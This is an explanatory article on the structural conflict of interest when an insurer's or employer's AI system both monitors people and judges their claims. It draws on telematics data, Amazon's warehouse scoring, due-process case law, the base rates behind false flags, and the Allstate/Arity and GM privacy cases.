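# Conflicts of interest when one AI system both monitors people and judges their claims

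## What the conflict is and where it arises

Insurers and employers use software to record what people do and, increasingly, to decide from that record whether to pay a claim, what premium to charge, or whom to warn or dismiss. A *combined system* is one AI system, or one operator's set of linked systems, that does both jobs. The operator often keeps the money saved when the system finds someone at fault. This creates a *structural conflict of interest*, in which whoever decides gains from deciding one way, whatever anyone intends.

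In an invented example, Ruth's car insurer gives her a discount for keeping an app on her phone that records every trip. An uninsured driver swerves into her lane. She brakes hard, her phone slides out of the cup holder, and a second later the cars collide. Ruth claims $20,000 under her uninsured motorist coverage. Her own insurer must pay what the other driver would have owed her, so in most US states any fault assigned to Ruth reduces the payment. The insurer's claims software retrieves the trip record, finds hard braking and a moving phone just before the impact, and classifies her as distracted. It assigns her half of the fault, and the insurer offers $10,000.

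The recording is accurate, since the phone did move, but the inference that a hand moved it is wrong. This mistake can go uncorrected even if nobody at the company wishes Ruth ill, because it saves the company $10,000 and finding it would take staff time.

### Record, score, decide, review

Ruth's case has four steps, and every combined system has some version of them. The app *records* her driving. Software *scores* the record, here by labelling her distracted. The recorded and inferred data together are *behavioural evidence*. The claims software then *decides* the claim, or largely determines the outcome. A decision that leaves the person worse off is an *adverse decision*. The last step is *review*, which may be anything from a brief check by a supervisor to a full appeal.

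Real insurers have apps much like Ruth's. These apps use *telematics*, the collection of driving data by a phone, a plug-in device or the car itself. *The mobile app for Snapshot®* (2023), the customer terms of the large US insurer Progressive, covers all four steps. The app collects speed, location, time, phone use and sensor readings, and infers whether the phone's owner was driving or riding as a passenger. Progressive turns the data into a driver score, which can bring a discount or, in some states, a surcharge. Customers also agree that the company may use the data for "liability and coverage determinations" and for fraud investigations. For review, customers can correct a trip's category for a limited time. If they correct too many, Progressive may remove them from the monitoring programme, but not from the insurance itself. The company also warns that its crash detection can mistake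 other events for collisions.

USAA, another insurer, also warns customers that it may use their driving data in a claims investigation, and its New York terms let drivers dispute which trips are theirs. Such terms establish what an insurer may do, but not how often claims handlers actually check the trip log. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) saw "substantial promise" in telematics for reducing accidents, but listed unfair claims settlement among its risks.

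In workplace monitoring, the best-documented case is Amazon's warehouses. The US Senate's labour committee (HELP) listed three requirements Amazon sets for its warehouse workers: a number of tasks per hour (the "rate"), a time limit for each task, and a limit on idle time. The score is the gap between a worker's performance and the target. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* quotes a 2018 letter to the US labour board describing a system that generates warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon fired some 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at one Baltimore site over about a year, roughly a tenth of the workforce there.

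Amazon denied that it fires people by machine, and the letter does describe a review step. According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, managers ask workers about unexplained absences and can stop a warning if the answer satisfies them. After several warnings, though, termination follows automatically, so managers review the warnings but not the dismissal. Workers may also be unable to check the score. Fairwork (2024), a research project on working conditions, describes a British warehouse worker who has to meet the rate to avoid coaching or discipline but doesn't really know how Amazon calculates it.

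It is hard to tell how common such systems are, because surveys also count much milder software. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% reported at least one tool that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, which could be as simple as a scheduling program. The average was 79% in four European countries, and the figure for Japan was 40%. Tools that sanction poor performance, which come closest to a combined system, had an adoption rate of only 14% across all six countries. Among managers who used any of the tools, 28% saw unclear accountability for wrong decisions as a problem.

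*Claims automation* is software that sorts, values, approves or denies requests for payment. The record may be a repair estimate, a medical file or a trip log like Ruth's, and the score may be a value or a suspicion of fraud. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the joint body of US state insurance regulators, surveyed 193 auto insurers for a report issued in December 2022. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 88% used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it. Hilton's *NAIC survey* reports that claims were the most common use, ahead of marketing and fraud detection, and that only a minority used AI for underwriting or pricing. Those figures are four years old and include intentions. A newer survey of health insurers asked about current use, which NAIC (2025) put at 84%. Neither survey figure shows how many insurers feed their own monitoring data into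 claims decisions, which would be the most useful number here.

### The rule against judging one's own cause

The objection to Ruth's insurer rests on an old rule that nobody may decide their own case. A Roman imperial decree of 376 set out the rule, and the English judge Edward Coke gave it its familiar wording in the seventeenth century. English courts came to apply it strictly. In 1852 the House of Lords held that the Lord Chancellor should not have sat in a canal company's case because he owned shares in the company, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him.

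The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try liquor cases from anywhere in their county without a jury. The village of North College Hill had 1,104 inhabitants, in a county of more than half a million. Its mayor issued a warrant for Tumey, who was in another village, then tried him for possessing liquor, convicted him, fined him $100 and ordered him jailed until he paid. The mayor received $12 in costs for the conviction and would have received nothing for an acquittal. Such fees brought him about $100 a month on top of his salary. The deputies and detectives who gathered the evidence received 15% of each fine, and the village treasury also received a share. In less than eight months of 1923, the court collected over $20,000.

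Chief Justice Taft, writing for the Court, reversed the conviction because of both the mayor's own fee and his responsibility for village finances, which the fines supported. A procedure fails Taft's test if it could tempt an "average man" on the bench to convict on too little proof, whether or not the judge was corrupt. Taft granted that some mayors would ignore the $12, but thought this irrelevant. Ohio argued that Tumey was plainly guilty and had received the minimum fine. Taft answered that a defendant has a right to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him.

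Taft wrote that a legislature may pay informers who find evidence a percentage of what they help to recover, but that the Constitution forbids giving the judge a stake in the outcome. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court later let a conviction stand where the mayor drew a fixed salary whether he convicted or acquitted. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), it held that a village's dependence on fines disqualified its mayor from judging, and that the chance of a fresh trial in another court did not cure the problem. By analogy, an operator with a stake in its first decision can't answer the objection just by pointing to an appeal.

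Besides money, the other concern is that whoever builds a case will also believe it. The law is far more lenient about this than about financial conflicts. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board had investigated a doctor, Duane Larkin, for practising under another name and splitting fees, among other things, and then scheduled its own hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that combining investigation and judgment does not "without more" violate due process.

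Justice White's opinion starts from a presumption that officials are honest and can change their minds. Anyone who objects must give a specific reason to think the officials have prejudged the case, and Larkin had not. His lawyer had attended the investigative hearings, and he could contest the evidence at the next one. White called the issue "substantial" and noted that Congress bars the investigating staff of most federal agencies from taking part in the decision, though the bar does not cover the agency's heads. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* explains that, largely because of this ruling, the accepted view is that a federal agency may investigate, charge and judge. White treated financial interest separately, citing *Tumey*, because it makes a decision-maker's bias too probable to tolerate.

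Ruth's insurer combines monitoring with judging claims, and it also has a financial stake in the outcome. It is doubtful how far White's presumption applies to software, because he relied on people of "conscience and intellectual discipline" being able to look at a case afresh. Whether a model can set aside its own earlier reading of a sensor trace needs to be tested.

Ruth still could not sue under either case, because both apply the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds courts and public bodies. In *American Mfrs. Mut. Ins. Co. v. Sullivan* (1999), injured workers in Pennsylvania complained that insurers had withheld payment for disputed medical treatment without notice or a hearing. State law expressly allowed insurers to do this while an outside reviewer examined the treatment. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state's permission did not make a private insurer's choice an act of the state,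 so the Amendment did not apply. The same reasoning covers private employers, though not public ones. Contracts, insurance regulation and employment law do bind private operators, and under *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008) courts reviewing certain employee benefit denials weigh the insurer's double role as one factor. For most of the systems described above, then, *Tumey* supports an argument about incentives but does not give anyone an enforceable right.

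### How software carries a conflict

The people who build, tune and buy a claims model have interests that can influence it in several ways. This is true even though the model itself has nothing to gain from its decisions, unlike the mayor with his $12.

One source of the conflict is the training data, because a claims model learns from old files. If handlers used to mark claims like Ruth's as distracted driving, and few customers had the energy to fight, the model learns to mark similar claims the same way, whether or not the drivers were distracted.

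The conflict also arises in setting the threshold. A model typically produces a number, such as the estimated probability that the driver was handling her phone, and someone at the insurer chooses the number above which the company disputes the claim. Suppose 1,000 drivers file crash claims and 50 of them were handling their phones. That 5% is the *base rate*, the share of people or claims that are at fault, before anyone examines the evidence. Suppose the software correctly flags 90% of those 50 drivers, or 45, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, or 95. Each of the 95 is a *false positive*, a finding of fault against someone who was not at fault. Ruth is one of them, and they outnumber the correct findings by about two to one. A higher threshold would clear many of the 95 but miss some of the 45. Where to set it depends on how bad each kind of error is, so accuracy alone can't settle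 the question, and the company setting it saves money on wrong flags as well as right ones.

Performance targets can create a conflict gradually. If managers judge a claims department by its average payout, engineers will keep the versions of the software that lower the average, even if nobody tells them to deny valid claims. A system's *objective* is the quantity it is trained, tuned or rewarded to increase, and it may differ considerably from the system's advertised purpose. Payment terms can create the same conflict, since an outside software vendor that earns a share of the savings makes more money when payouts fall.

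In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, attorneys at Cohen Ziffer advise policyholders in coverage disputes to demand the AI's training data. They argue that payout-optimising software may support an allegation of bad faith against the insurer, and that the limits insurers set on their use of AI may conflict with precedent on good faith. Their advice takes the policyholders' side, and it shows where a conflict might arise without establishing that any particular insurer has one.

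### Data, model, organisation, money

Complaints about combined systems tend to conflate four things that an operator can join: the data, the model, the organisation and the money. In practice, some can be joined while others are kept separate, and a remedy for one may not affect the others.

Data can travel between companies with no common owner. General Motors agreed in October 2026 to pay $220 million to settle claims by 35 states and the District of Columbia over its Smart Driver programme. *GM to Pay $220M to Settle Privacy Claims* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the states alleged GM sold driving data to brokers, who sold it to insurers, who used it to set and sometimes raise rates. GM stood to gain from selling the data whether or not a driver's premium went up. One stream of data can also serve both an employer and an insurer. Under Progressive's *Smart Haul® and Snapshot ProView® Privacy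 Statement*, which covers commercial vehicles, a business in the ProView programme gets reports on driving behaviour, and the insurer may use the same data to determine liability and coverage.

When the two roles share a model, the same model reads the sensor trace and judges the claim. If it misreads the data from Ruth's phone, it then bases its judgment on that error, and no second reader checks the data first. This can also happen across organisations, if a monitoring company and an insurer license the same model.

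With organisations, who owns them matters more than what they are called. Texas sued Allstate and its subsidiary Arity. Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025) reports the state's allegations that the two companies gathered location data on over 45 million people through software hidden in mobile apps, and that Allstate would use the data in its own underwriting and sell it to other insurers. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. A trial judge dismissed the case in April 2025 because neither company had sufficient ties to Texas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). The appeal judges who heard argument in May 2026 seemed divided, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026).

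The Supreme Court would not tolerate a judge with a financial stake in the outcome, and reorganising a company does not necessarily remove such a stake. The Wisconsin medical board both investigated and judged, but nothing in the case suggested that its members profited from a suspension. An insurer could separate the two roles by sending Ruth's file to an outside firm with its own staff and model, but pay that firm a fee for every claim it reduces. The firm would then have the same financial reason to find against her that the mayor had to convict Tumey.

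## How monitoring turns behaviour into evidence

The file on Ruth's claim will contain entries such as "hard braking" and "phone use", whether her insurer judges the claim itself or sends it to an outside firm. Software infers both from sensor readings in several steps, and a claims handler who sees only the labels can't tell whether a step went wrong.

### From sensor readings to hard braking

A phone estimates its position and speed from satellite signals. Its accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, and its gyroscope measures rotation. Wahlström, Skog and Händel (2016), in *Smartphone-based Vehicle Telematics*, call these sensors generally poor and note that phone makers did not choose them with driving in mind. In one evaluation they cite, the phones' position estimates were accurate to within 10 metres 95% of the time, which is often enough to identify the street but not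 the lane. The phone may also be in a cup holder, a bag or a hand, so the software has to work out which way the car is facing relative to the phone before it can tell braking from turning.

Some recorded trips never happened. *Data Mining of Telematics Data* (2023) describes insurance records of trips that lasted three seconds, with an average speed of 1,560 km/h and a maximum speed of zero. *Extracting Insights from Large-Scale Telematics Data for ITS Applications* (2025) excludes about 5 million journeys from its Virginia car data because they were unlikely to be real. Most had only one or two data points. Impossible speeds are easy to spot and delete, but the record produced by a phone sliding off a seat looks plausible and stays in the data.

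The software records an event when a reading crosses a threshold, and researchers disagree about where to set it. *Cognitive and brain reserve predict decline in adverse driving behaviors*, a study of older drivers, counts a loss of 8 mph or more in one second as hard braking. *Potentially Inappropriate Medication Use and Hard Braking Events in Older Drivers* uses 0.4 g, or about 8.8 mph per second. *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (Liu, Racz and colleagues, 2022) uses 5 metres per second squared, or about 11 mph per second. Losing 10 mph in a second is therefore hard braking under the first two definitions but not the third. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* points out that researchers with different definitions can count different numbers of near-crashes in the same driving.

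Liu and colleagues at Google also measured how often phones are wrong about hard braking. They used data from drivers who had connected their phones to the car's screen, so they could check each jolt of the phone against the car's wheel speed to see whether the car had really braked hard. They then tested three ways of detecting hard braking from the phone's sensors alone.

The simplest method flagged hard braking when the accelerometer reading passed a threshold. It did slightly worse than guessing (0.482 on a standard scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), because other movements, such as dropping the phone on the floor of the car, also register as large accelerations. A threshold on satellite speed did much better, and a neural network trained on all the sensors did best. At a setting that caught 60% of real hard braking, 13% of the network's flags were wrong. At a stricter setting,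 only 4% were wrong, but the network missed four in five real events. These figures are for Google's detector, and an insurer's may be better or worse.

The software can be right that the car braked hard without showing that the driver was at fault. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), also from Google researchers, treats hard braking as an evasive manoeuvre and finds more crashes on stretches of road where drivers brake hard more often. *The Harsh Truth* (2026) maps 3.4 million harsh braking and acceleration events onto 24,673 stretches of road in Milan, partly to study how they relate to cycle lane design. Both papers use hard braking to learn about roads, whereas an insurer uses it to learn about drivers. Both uses can be sound on average, since dangerous roads and careless drivers both cause sudden stops. But neither use can show that Ruth braked because another car swerved, which her phone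 did not record.

### Whose trip was it?

The next step is to assign the trip to a person. A device fixed in the car can register that the car moved, but not who drove it. A phone usually travels with its owner, who may be a passenger. Wahlström and colleagues add that in many countries car insurance is tied to the vehicle, which makes a phone an awkward source of data for it.

Researchers can avoid the problem of working out who was driving by choosing their drivers. *Judge Me in Context* (2023) includes only people who own exactly one car and don't share it. An insurer can't turn away every family with two drivers and one car, so it has to guess who was driving. In *Automatically identifying a mobile phone user's position within a vehicle*, Knutson, Kramer and colleagues (2021) used the phone's camera to tell whether its user was in the driver's seat, and were right 94.9% of the time. Even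 at that accuracy, the method would be wrong about roughly 50 people in every 1,000, and an app without access to the camera has less information to use.

*The Alabama VIP older driver study rationale and design* describes a more careful procedure. Research staff first identify the driver and remove trips by anyone else. When the car's sensors then detect a large change in speed or position, trained analysts watch the video to see what happened. This takes time and money, and it can clear the driver as easily as incriminate her. Ruth's insurer could similarly look for a dashcam recording or a witness, but it has a financial reason not to.

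### How events become a score

*Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (2023) describes how one insurance app turns events into a score. The app rates each trip on attention, obedience to speed limits, cautiousness, and outside circumstances such as rush-hour driving. More phone use per kilometre lowers the attention score, and more risky manoeuvres lower the score for smooth driving. These counts leave out the reason for each event, so a driver loses points whether she brakes for a child or because she was following too closely.

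Some factors in driving scores have little to do with how well a person drives. In a court filing against GM, the Nebraska Attorney General alleges that outside companies calculated a "Driving Score" for each customer from risk factors GM had developed. These included hard braking and driving over 80 mph, but also late-night driving and whether the passenger wore a seat belt. Late-night driving may well predict crashes, so it makes sense to use it in setting a price, but it is weak evidence that a nurse driving home from a night shift caused a particular crash. Tesla, which also sells car insurance, computes its own driving score.

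Small errors accumulate in a score because monitoring is continuous. If an app wrongly records one event in every hundred trips, a driver who makes 1,000 trips a year ends up with ten false events on record.

### Allstate and Arity

The litigation against Allstate and Arity concerns all of these steps. Texas sued first, in January 2025. According to WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025), the state alleges that Allstate, through Arity, paid app developers millions of dollars to build its tracking code into their apps. Allstate allegedly preferred apps that already used location data, so that customers would not notice anything new, and collected data at least every 15 seconds.

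Besides positions, the code recorded what the Texas complaint calls "derived events". Technology Law's *Texas AG Ken Paxton Takes Action Against Allstate* lists speeding and distracted driving among them. The sensor data alone did not identify anyone, so Allstate allegedly licensed names, phone numbers and device identifiers from the app publishers and matched them to the sensor data. This matching can establish whose phone it was, but not who was driving.

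The Texas case stalled over whether the state's courts have jurisdiction over the companies. The private cases have got further. Carrier Management, a trade publication, describes one brought by Kaytlin Roque, a Californian who used the family-tracking app Life360 and was not an Allstate customer. Her insurer's quote in December 2024 was almost triple what she had paid in 2022, though she had had no accidents or tickets. In her complaint, Roque infers that Arity's data explains the increase but does not prove it. She may be right, but car insurance prices rose steeply across the United States in those years.

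A federal court combined 15 such suits into one. In *In re Allstate and Arity Consumer Privacy Litigation*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 39 people brought 38 claims, and Allstate asked Judge Jeremy Daniel to dismiss all of them. At that stage a judge must assume the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decide only whether they would amount to a violation. Daniel's ruling, which the National Law Review (2026) dates to March 3, 2026, therefore contains no finding about what Allstate or Arity did.

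The credit-reporting claim matters most for combined systems. The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs companies that sell reports on consumers, including reports that insurers use. The plaintiffs say that Arity's code "had no way to reliably determine whether a person was driving". It allegedly recorded people as drivers while they rode in buses, taxis and friends' cars, and on a roller coaster. Daniel held that a report can break the law if it is materially misleading, even if every reading in it is technically correct, and that omitting the fact that a person was not driving would make it misleading in this way. If the same reasoning held in a claims dispute, Ruth could object to the label "distracted" without denying that her phone moved. The plaintiffs also allege that Arity knew its data was deficient, which would make punitive damages possible if they can prove it.

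The wiretap claim survived on narrower grounds. Federal law allows interception of a communication if one party consents, and Daniel agreed with Allstate that the app makers had consented by installing the code. But the exception does not apply to anyone who intercepts a message in order to commit a separate crime or civil wrong, and the alleged credit-reporting violation qualified as one. The wiretap law excludes signals from tracking devices, so it did not cover most of the location data, but the data on phone use and driver attention helped the claim survive.

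Allstate won parts of the ruling. Regulators approve insurance rates, so under a rule called the filed rate doctrine the plaintiffs can't use many of their state-law claims to recover the extra premiums they say they paid. They can still seek the fixed sums that some statutes provide. Daniel also dismissed two computer-hacking claims because the plaintiffs had not suffered the kind of loss those laws cover. KSL's *Allstate must face privacy lawsuit over cellphone tracking of drivers* reports three dismissed claims out of 38.

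Allstate's main defence is that customers agreed to share their data, "after a clear notice and explicit opt-in process". It also argued in court that the plaintiffs had never alleged that it captured their own data or that their rates went up. Arity's president, Gary Hallgren, told Carrier Management in 2024 that customers give a separate consent before an insurer sees their data for a quote. Daniel refused to consider the apps' terms at this stage because the two sides dispute which versions applied and who accepted them. Consent, the accuracy of the data and its effect on anyone's premium all remain to be proved.

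### The order against General Motors

GM's cars recorded how people drove them. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that GM had enrolled drivers in its Smart Driver feature through a confusing process and sold their data without proper consent. GM recorded some drivers' locations every three seconds. It sold records of every instance of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set rates and refuse cover.

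The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info* reports that the data brokers Verisk and LexisNexis used each car's identification number to link its driving events to a customer. Their reports typically covered six months of driving. Because the number identifies the car and not the driver, a report could attribute a teenager's hard braking to a parent. Many drivers learned of the tracking only when their insurer raised their premium or cancelled their policy. One told GM's customer service: "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

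The FTC finalized its order in January 2026, as MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026) reported. According to the FTC, the order bars GM from giving location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must, with some exceptions, get express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from its cars. It must also let customers obtain their data, ask for its deletion, and opt out of collection. GM said it had already ended Smart Driver and its contracts with the two brokers, and that the order goes beyond what the law requires.

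The order settles allegations, so no court tested the FTC's account. The duties the FTC lists concern consent and access, and none requires anyone to check whether a braking event reflected bad driving. The same is true of GM's settlement with the states, in which the company also agreed to limit the data it collects, as Stempel reports. Accuracy may get more attention in a private case in Georgia. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers’ Data* (2026) reports that a judge there let credit-reporting claims against LexisNexis and Verisk go ahead in April 2026.

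### Scanners, keyboards and van cameras

A worker's record goes through the same steps. A warehouse scanner logs the time of each scan, and software labels the gap between two scans idle if it exceeds a set number of minutes. The worker's login ties the gap to a name, and the software adds up the gaps and compares the total with a target. Attribution is easier here than in a car, provided that nobody borrows a scanner. The record is weakest on context, because a jammed conveyor, a spill, a request for help from a colleague and a long chat all leave the same gap. When Amazon's managers ask a worker about unexplained time, the worker has to remember what happened and persuade them without supporting evidence from the log.

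Keyboard activity shows even less of a person's work. Kantor and Sundaram reported in *The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score* (*New York Times*, 2022) that software at UnitedHealth marked social workers as idle when they stopped typing to counsel patients in drug treatment. The software's accurate record of typing was a poor measure of their job.

In 2021 Amazon began equipping its delivery vans, which contractors operate, with Netradyne cameras that can capture both the driver and the road. Software in the cameras flags signs of unsafe driving, such as following too closely, missing a stop sign or looking away from the road. Several drivers told Vice's *Motherboard* that year that the cameras also flagged them when another car cut in front of them or when they checked their side mirrors. These events lowered their scores and could cost them bonuses.

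The first complaint is understandable, because a rule that measures the distance to the car ahead will detect a violation when someone cuts in, regardless of who made the gap too short. The footage would show this, so unlike in Ruth's case, the facts in the driver's favour are already on file, but they only help if someone looks at them. Amazon told CNBC that accidents fell by 48% in a trial of the cameras in 2020. That would be a large benefit if it held up, but the company's statement gave no comparison group. Neither the statement nor the drivers' accounts give an error rate, so they don't show whether wrong flags were rare.

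### Why most flags can be wrong

How likely a flagged claim is to be false depends on the detector's error rate and on the base rate, the share of all claims that are false. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are false. Its detector catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 180 false claims and 490 honest ones, so about 73% of the flagged claims are honest.

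| | False claims | Honest claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are right, or about 27%. The general formula multiplies the base rate by the share of false claims that the detector catches, and divides the result by the share of all claims that it flags:

(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 0.27

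The vendor could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of about 95%, because the detector classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 claims correctly. A program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

A larger share of flags is correct when more of the claims are false. If 1,000 of the 10,000 claims were false, the same detector would produce 900 correct flags and 450 wrong ones, so two flags in three would be right. An insurer can get closer to this by running the detector only on claims that already look suspicious for some other reason. It could also use a detector that flags fewer honest claims. If the detector flagged 1% of them instead of 5%, about 65% of its flags would be right with 200 false claims. A flag that is right 27% of the time is a reasonable ground for a second look, since it is more than 13 times as likely to be right as a random pick, but if the insurer refused to pay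 every flagged claim, nearly three in four refusals would be wrong.

Google's braking detector had the same difficulty. The threshold on satellite speed scored 0.970 on the scale that ignores the base rate but only 0.221 on a measure that takes it into account. The neural network could be set to catch 99% of hard braking while wrongly flagging 4% of other jolts. But the accelerometer method's very low score suggests that hard braking made up about one jolt in 200, and at that rate only about one in nine of the network's flags would be right. A cautious user would therefore presumably choose a stricter setting and accept that it misses more hard braking.

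Base rates can also differ between groups. Liu and colleagues compared areas by the share of residents with a degree. On the measure that depends on the base rate, their network did about 5% worse in the areas with the fewest graduates than in the group where it did best. Nearly all the gap disappeared once they corrected for how rare hard braking was in each group's data. An operator could therefore treat everyone's sensor readings identically and still be wrong more often when it flags people in one neighbourhood than in another.

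### What drivers gain

Insurers say that telematics lowers premiums for good drivers, and Hallgren argues that the saving can be meaningful for many people. Many of the programmes described in *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* reward a good score with cashback, vouchers or a discount on renewal. Some regulators forbid insurers to raise a price because of driving data, according to *Enhancing Claim Classification with Feature Extraction from Anomaly-Detection-Derived Routine and Peculiarity Profiles* (2022). Where that rule applies, a customer with a bad score can lose the discount but can't be charged extra for the score.

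Showing that monitoring makes people drive better is harder. The same paper notes that prices based on driving tend to attract safer drivers, so monitored customers would have fewer crashes even if the app changed nothing. Jin and Vasserman, in *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), addressed this with records from a large US insurer that monitored new customers for a limited period. They found that monitoring did attract safer drivers, but also estimated that drivers became about 30% safer while they were monitored. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, in *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (2019), found that customers' daily hard braking fell by an average of 21% after six months in such a programme.

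The first result is more persuasive because it is based on the claims drivers made. The second is based on the behaviour the insurer scores, and customers may have learned to avoid setting off the sensor rather than to drive safely. Still, the two results together make it likely that monitoring prevents some crashes, at least while people know about it and have money at stake.

An insurer can provide these benefits without using the record to decide who caused a crash. It could give Ruth her discount, warn her when she brakes too often, and keep the trip data out of her claim files. That would hurt some drivers, since an accurate record can also prove that a driver was not speeding. Ruth might reasonably want the right to use her own data in a claim even if her insurer can't.

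## How the evidence becomes a denial or a dismissal

Ruth's trip record does not harm her until a person or a program acts on it. That can happen in four ways, which differ mainly in how much a person has to do before the insurer refuses to pay.

Software can apply a rule automatically. If Ruth's policy said the company pays half whenever a phone moves in the five seconds before a crash, nobody would need to review her file. Software can also score her claim and, if the score is high, send it to investigators, who may still clear her. It can recommend a result, such as assigning her half the fault, for a claims handler to approve or change. Or nobody may read the record until Ruth disputes the offer and the insurer's lawyer produces it as evidence.

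In practice these routes overlap, because a handler who approves every recommendation within seconds adds little to an automatic rule. The most notorious automated denials, by Michigan's unemployment agency and the health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth, relied on wage reports, claim forms and medical records rather than on devices that recorded what people did. The cases below all involve some form of monitoring, and most are less well known.

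### Breathing machines and idle scanners

People with sleep apnoea, whose airway closes repeatedly during the night, often sleep with a machine that blows air through a mask to keep it open. Many of these machines log when they are used and send the log to the manufacturer, and the machine's supplier can retrieve it. Tony Schmidt, a Texan who uses one, told ProPublica in 2018 that he learned of this when his supplier emailed him a report on his usage. When he complained, he found out that his insurer was getting the data too. ProPublica reporter Marshall Allen wrote that insurers might not cover the machine or its supplies if a patient uses it too little.

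Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, publishes its rule. A patient must use the machine for at least four hours a night on 70% of nights (21 out of 30) within some period of 30 consecutive days in the first three months. Over those 30 days, a patient who wears the mask for 3 hours and 50 minutes every night gets 115 hours of treatment and fails, while one who wears it for exactly four hours on 21 nights and not at all on the other nine gets 84 hours and passes.

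The rule has a sensible purpose, since an unused machine doesn't help the patient. But the log doesn't record why a patient uses the machine too little, so someone with a badly fitting mask looks the same as someone who has given up. The manufacturer, the supplier and the insurer are usually separate companies that share the data, and only the insurer saves money when a patient fails to meet the rule. The supplier may well want the patient to meet it, because otherwise it loses the rental income.

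In 2022, Vice's *Motherboard* reported on internal documents from Amazon's Staten Island warehouse that set limits on idle time, or "time off task." A worker could get a written warning for 30 minutes in one day. Amazon could dismiss a worker for 120 minutes in one day, or for 30 minutes on each of three days within a year. The company had said in 2021 that it would average this time over a longer period, which should make one bad shift matter less.

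France's data protection regulator described finer measurements at Amazon's French warehouses in a December 2023 decision, which Amazon contested. The warehouse software logged a gap of ten minutes or more between scans as idle time and counted gaps of one to ten minutes separately. It also flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, as a sign of careless work, so the same scanner data could get a worker into trouble for being too slow or too fast.

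Amazon collects the data, sets the limits and employs the managers, but its software only counts minutes. The manager who asks about a gap judges whether the worker was to blame for it. Amazon's financial stake is also less direct than the mayor's $12. It has to hire and train a replacement for anyone it dismisses, so it gains mostly from the work that other employees do to avoid being dismissed.

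### Claims that failed for lack of data

In Britain, some drivers have lost claims because their insurer had no driving data for the crash. Several took their cases to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free public body that settles disputes between customers and financial firms and publishes its decisions.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4697146* (2024) concerns Mr L, a driver whose policy with Advantage required him to pair a small device in his car with his phone on every trip. He lost control and wrecked the car in August 2023, with no other vehicle involved. Advantage had no data for the crash and refused to pay for the car. Its terms allowed this if the driver was at fault and the company could "reasonably show" that he had deliberately misused the device or the app.

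Advantage's case for misuse was circumstantial. Advantage had received no data for 130 days when it sent Mr L a warning on 8 August. He recorded two trips that day, and according to the data from one, he was tapping his phone while going round a roundabout at 64 mph. The data then stopped again, four days before the crash. Advantage argued that he switched the system off whenever it caught him driving badly, and suspected from his past driving that he had been on his phone when he crashed. Mr L replied that he had been on a flyover, that a passenger might have been using the phone, and that he had not disconnected anything on purpose.

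The ombudsman service's investigator sided with Mr L because she found the terms unclear and did not accept that the missing data was material to the loss. The ombudsman, Daniel Martin, overruled her. He wrote that even if he accepted some of Mr L's points, the missing data had made it harder for Advantage to understand the crash and possibly its own liability. That is a reasonable view of a policy that costs less in exchange for monitoring the driver. But the two trips of 8 August served as evidence that Mr L had a motive to hide his driving, and his objections to what they showed did not change the result.

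The insurer Ageas refused a claim from a second driver, Mr H, although nobody blamed his driving. His car was stationary at about 2.30 in the morning when another vehicle hit it. His policy required him to keep Bluetooth on and his phone charged above 10% during every journey, but the app had logged Bluetooth going off at 9.17 the evening before. He had driven since then, so that trip was not recorded. When Mr H suggested that the device was faulty, Ageas asked the device's supplier, which said it was working. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5563273* (2025) upheld the refusal.

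Ageas lost a similar case, *DRN-4745586*, in which it had contacted a customer about an earlier disconnection but not about the one relevant to the claim. The ombudsman thought the customer could reasonably assume that everything was working, and told Ageas to reconsider the claim. A missing record therefore doesn't always defeat a claim. But where the terms are clear and the insurer sent the warnings, a customer can lose the value of a car because a phone battery was flat.

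### Policies cancelled on a reading

Cancelling a policy raises the same problems as denying a claim, but the insurer's financial incentives are different. An insurer that wrongly denies a valid claim keeps the money it owed, while wrongly cancelling a good driver's policy loses it a profitable customer. It therefore has some reason to get cancellations right, though perhaps not enough for anyone to check them.

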